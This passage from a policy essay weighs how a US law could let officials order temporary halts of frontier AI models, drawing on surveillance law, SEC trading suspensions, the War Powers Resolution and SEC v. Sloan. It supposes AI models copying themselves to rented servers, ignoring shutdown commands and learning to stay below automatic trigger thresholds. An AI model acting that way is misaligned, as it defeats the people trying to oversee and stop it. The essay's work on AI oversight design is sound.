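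The same law gives lower-ranking officials a shorter power. If a foreigner under lawful surveillance turns out to have entered the United States, the head of an intelligence agency can let the surveillance continue for up to 72 hours when stopping would put someone at risk of death or serious injury. An agency head can act for three days and the attorney general for seven, while a judge can approve 90 days or, for some targets, a year. Longer intrusions need approval from someone more independent, which seems a sensible pattern for AI too.

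### Suspending the stock market

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, can suspend trading in one stock for up to 10 business days without anyone else's agreement. It can also suspend all trading for up to 90 calendar days. *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020), a note by the law firm Sidley, says the SEC can do this if the president "is notified and does not disapprove," which could suggest that the president's silence is enough.

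Under the U.S. Code, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend all trading only after the president has told it that he or she does not disapprove. The president must therefore concur before the suspension takes effect rather than ratify it afterwards, and the SEC cannot act if the president cannot be reached. The SEC must also first consult the treasury secretary, the Federal Reserve and the futures regulator, unless the emergency makes that impracticable.

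The SEC has a separate power to impose emergency restrictions on the markets immediately. These orders last up to 10 business days, or up to 30 calendar days if the commission finds that the emergency still exists. The president can cancel them. This is closer to ratification but has the opposite default, because an order stays in force if the president does nothing. For an AI halt, letting the president cancel the order would also be a weak check, since the president may have wanted the halt.

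Congress has already lengthened that limit once, from 10 business days to 30 calendar days, which is about twice as long. Two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001) had proposed a longer limit of 30 business days, and sometimes as many as 90 calendar days. A bad AI incident could create similar pressure to lengthen a short limit on AI halts.

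### A deadline that presidents evade

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 applies ratification to war. The U.S. president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must then stop using those forces within 60 days unless Congress declares war or authorizes the fighting. U.S. involvement is therefore supposed to end if Congress does nothing.

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline was not enough to end the war with Iran in 2026. President Trump notified Congress of the war on March 2, so the deadline fell on May 1, as CBS News reported. That day he told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire on April 7. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) disputes this, because the United States was still blockading Iran and a US destroyer had fired on an Iranian vessel on April 19. According to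 Anderson's *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026), the administration was still pursuing the war in late November, almost seven months after the deadline.

Earlier presidents avoided the limit in other ways. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were too limited to count as hostilities. In 1987 and 1988 the Reagan administration treated each clash with Iran in the Persian Gulf as a separate event, which restarted the 60 days each time. Just Security calls this "salami-slicing."

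No one has been able to make presidents obey the deadline. When both chambers voted in June to end the Iran war, a White House official dismissed the vote as insignificant, and the legal scholar Scott Anderson said it wasn't clear who could sue to enforce it (Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), which summarizes a discussion among Anderson and other experts, adds that individual members of Congress almost certainly could not, and that members of the armed forces would have the strongest case. Proposed fixes include a much shorter deadline, clear definitions, a firmer ban on spending after the deadline and an explicit right to sue.

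A deadline on AI halts should be easier to enforce than the 60-day limit on wars. The president commands the armed forces, so a war goes on after day 60 unless the president stops it, but a halted model belongs to a company, which could turn it back on when the order lapsed. The company would also have a clear right to sue. But the law would have to state that all penalties end with the order, and prevent officials from halting the model again under a different law, such as the one behind the June export-control letter. Even then, a company that feared the White House might keep its model off until officials said they were satisfied.

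### Rasser's proposal

Rasser, who criticized the June order for leaving no middle course, has proposed such a timetable for AI. Congress would create an independent agency to review the security of frontier models. After a credible and acute warning, the agency could start a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would check the finding, and the agency would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and courts could review the result.

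Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order, which would involve a classified review and other agencies. Lesser problems would get a milder remedy, such as a software fix or restricted access.

Skeptics doubt that anyone can assess a frontier model in 72 hours, since developers test their own for months. Rasser replies that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from a pre-release review. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five leading developers. Rasser's answer is good for the kind of warning Amazon gave in June, but less convincing for a failure nobody had tested for. The center also has only about 30 staff.

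The larger problem is that the review comes before the order. If officials had a 5% risk each hour of losing the ability to stop a system, then after waiting 72 hours they would have only about a 2.5% chance of still being able to stop it. If a model were already spreading, they would have to give the order at the start of the 72 hours.

The 30-day limit is also too long to have shortened the June halt, which lasted 18 days. If the proposal had been law then, most of the benefit would probably have come from checking Amazon's claim early and choosing a smaller remedy.

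### More agreement for larger or longer halts

The SEC can suspend trading in one stock by itself but needs the president's consent to close the whole market. An AI law could require more officials to agree to wider or longer halts. The limits below are only an illustration.

| Halt | Who could start it | When it would lapse | Who could extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | One official | After 72 hours | A three-member board, for up to 30 days |
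| All of one company's models | One official | After 48 hours | The board, for up to 14 days |
| Every frontier model in the country | Two officials from different departments | After 24 hours | The board and a judge, for up to 7 days at a time |

An official could get around the rule in the last row by sending separate orders to five companies on the same evening. To prevent this, the law would have to treat such orders as one if they were based on the same danger or together covered most of the market.

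A stronger objection to requiring two signatures for a nationwide halt is that a danger affecting every company may leave the least time to act. A single official could be allowed to halt the models known to be involved while seeking the second signature. If that still seemed too slow, Congress could allow one official to halt everything for a few hours. The safe duration would depend on how soon hospitals and power companies began to have trouble.

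### Letting several people start a halt

Ratification does not help if the only official who can start a halt refuses to. A law could deal with this by giving the power to order a short halt to each of several officials, such as the homeland security secretary, the commerce secretary and the head of a technical agency.

As calculated earlier, letting any one of three officials order a halt almost eliminates missed halts but causes many more unneeded ones. A short time limit makes the unneeded halts easier to accept. Out of 100 false alarms, the three officials would cause about 27 unneeded halts, or about 27 days of disruption if a panel ended each halt after a day. If only one official could order a halt, there would be 10 unneeded halts, but they would add up to 180 days if each lasted 18 days, as the one in June did.

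The arrangement also protects against political refusals, as long as the officials don't all refuse for the same reason. Suppose each official misses 40% of real emergencies, partly through mistakes and partly by refusing regardless of the evidence. If those failures are independent, all three would miss the same emergency only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). But if the president told all three to leave the AI running, having three would make little difference, so at least one should be someone the president can't easily dismiss.

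ControlAI would go further and give kill switches to developers, regulators and, eventually, world leaders. It warns that a developer who noticed a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. That delay is a real problem, but a company that could switch off a competitor's product, even for a day, would be tempted to do so. It would be safer to let any developer require an official to decide within an hour whether to halt the system.

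### Triggers agreed in advance

Some halts don't require a decision. US stock exchanges stop trading automatically when the market falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day, thresholds listed in Sidley's note. Falls of 7% and 13% pause trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. Because the halt is automatic, it doesn't depend on reaching the chairman of the SEC, and investors can't suspect that an official timed it to hurt a particular company. In March 2020 the 7% trigger stopped trading on four days.

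The method works for markets because everyone can see the price. There is no similar number for losing control of an AI system. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on criteria for detecting such incidents, and that developers write and practice escalation procedures.

A few events might already be clear enough to trigger an automatic pause, which would last until an official had looked at the evidence. Examples include a model that keeps running after its developer has sent a valid shutdown command, or outside confirmation that a model's weights are on a machine where they should not be. An attacker could set off such a trigger on purpose, and a capable AI system might learn to stay just below its threshold, so automatic triggers should add to officials' judgment rather than replace it.

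An official's silence could also trigger a halt. For example, a 24-hour halt might begin if nobody answered a serious warning within an hour. This would cover an official who was asleep or hoping that a colleague would decide. An official who wanted the AI to keep running would have to say so in writing.

### One Friday evening under three rules

This scenario is invented, including its times and probabilities. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a company reports that one of its models seems to be copying itself to rented servers. The responsible official reads the report and, by 7 p.m., wants a halt. A second official, whose agreement may be needed, is on a flight until midnight and then asks to see the server companies' network records. Those records arrive at 2 a.m. and make clear what happened. A three-member panel can meet by 6 p.m. on Saturday. Each hour before a halt carries a 5% risk that the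 model will get beyond anyone's control.

In one version, the records show that the danger is real.

| Hours after the report | Sole authority | Prior concurrence | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The official halts the model | The official wants a halt, but the model keeps running | The official halts the model for up to 72 hours |
| 6 | The model is off | The second official lands and asks for the records | The panel receives the official's written reasons |
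| 8 | The records confirm the copying | The records confirm the copying | The records confirm the copying |
| 9 | The model is off | The second official agrees, and the halt begins | The model is off |
| 24 | The halt continues until the official lifts it | The halt continues until the officials lift it | The panel extends the halt for 30 days |
| Risk of losing control before the halt | 5% | 37% | 5% |

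In the other version, the "copies" turn out to be a backup that an engineer had scheduled and forgotten to mention.

| Hours after the report | Sole authority | Prior concurrence | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The official halts the model | The model keeps running | The official halts the model for up to 72 hours |
| 6 | The model is off | The second official lands and asks for the records | The panel receives the official's written reasons |
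| 8 | The records show a backup, but the official wants further checks | The records show a backup | The records show a backup, but the official wants further checks |
| 9 | The model is off | The second official refuses, so there is no halt | The model is off |
| 24 | The model is off | The model is running | The panel rejects the order |
| 26 | The model is off | The model is running | The company restores access |
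| Total time off | 18 days, if officials are as slow as in June | None | About 25 hours |

Letting one official act and others ratify the decision afterwards works as well as sole authority when the danger is real, and loses about a day when it is not. Requiring the others to agree beforehand avoids losing that day but takes a much larger risk in a real emergency.

The scenario favors ratification because good evidence arrives overnight and the panel meets on time. If the records had taken five days, the panel would have had to decide without them. Letting the order lapse could then let a dangerous model run again, which is worse than the loss of information that mainly results when a surveillance order lapses. Congress could allow one short extension for missing evidence, but officials might come to treat it as part of the normal limit. The scenario also assumes that the official acts. If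 the official had refused, the model would have kept running under all three rules.

### Thirty-seven orders in a row

An official might get around a short time limit by reissuing the order each time it expires. The SEC did this when it suspected someone of manipulating the stock of a company called Canadian Javelin. It had the power to suspend trading in a stock for 10 days, and it issued 37 consecutive orders that stopped trading from April 1975 to May 1976. An earlier series of orders had also lasted more than a year.

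Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, challenged the orders and argued the case himself. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not use the same circumstances to keep renewing a suspension. It described suspending trading for even 10 days without notice or a hearing as "an awesome power." Sloan did not win until two years after trading had resumed, so an AI law should include the same rule from the start.

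Under the ruling, a newly discovered scheme could still justify a new suspension. AI companies update their models often, and researchers keep finding new ways past safeguards, so an official could probably find a new reason for a halt every week. It would be safer to require the second body to agree before any further halt of the same company's models within, say, three months.

The case also helps people who want to challenge short halts. The SEC argued that the court might have nothing left to decide, since no order was still in force. The justices heard the case anyway, because each order ended too quickly for a court to review it and Sloan could reasonably expect another. An AI company that faced repeated halts could use the justices' reasoning, though a customer affected by only one might find that harder.

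### Approval as a formality

The second body might approve nearly everything. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Judges had approved all four. No emergency excused the mistakes, but the judges had heard only the government's side.

An AI company would know about a halt and could contest it, which a surveillance target usually can't do, so approval should be much less automatic. But panel members would know that if they restored a model and it caused a disaster, people would blame them, while few would notice the harm from keeping it offline for another 30 days. Independent evaluators would help, as would requiring members who vote to extend a halt to explain why a smaller remedy would not work.

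### Damage before the review

Even a prompt review comes too late for some people. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) warns that a temporary suspension can become "a practical death sentence for a stock." The article discusses a July 2026 request by two Republican lawmakers that the SEC suspend trading in a Chinese company's stock for 10 business days whenever the government adds the company to certain national-security lists. Under that proposal, an emergency power would work partly as a punishment, and the harm could last long after the 10 days.

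A three-day AI halt could likewise drive customers to a competitor for good, or ruin a small firm that had built its product on the halted model. If the order covered every frontier model, a hospital could suffer serious harm before the panel met. Ratification limits how long a mistaken halt lasts, but the first few hours can still do damage. For a nationwide halt, that damage may be serious enough to justify asking a second person first, if there are even 20 minutes to find one.
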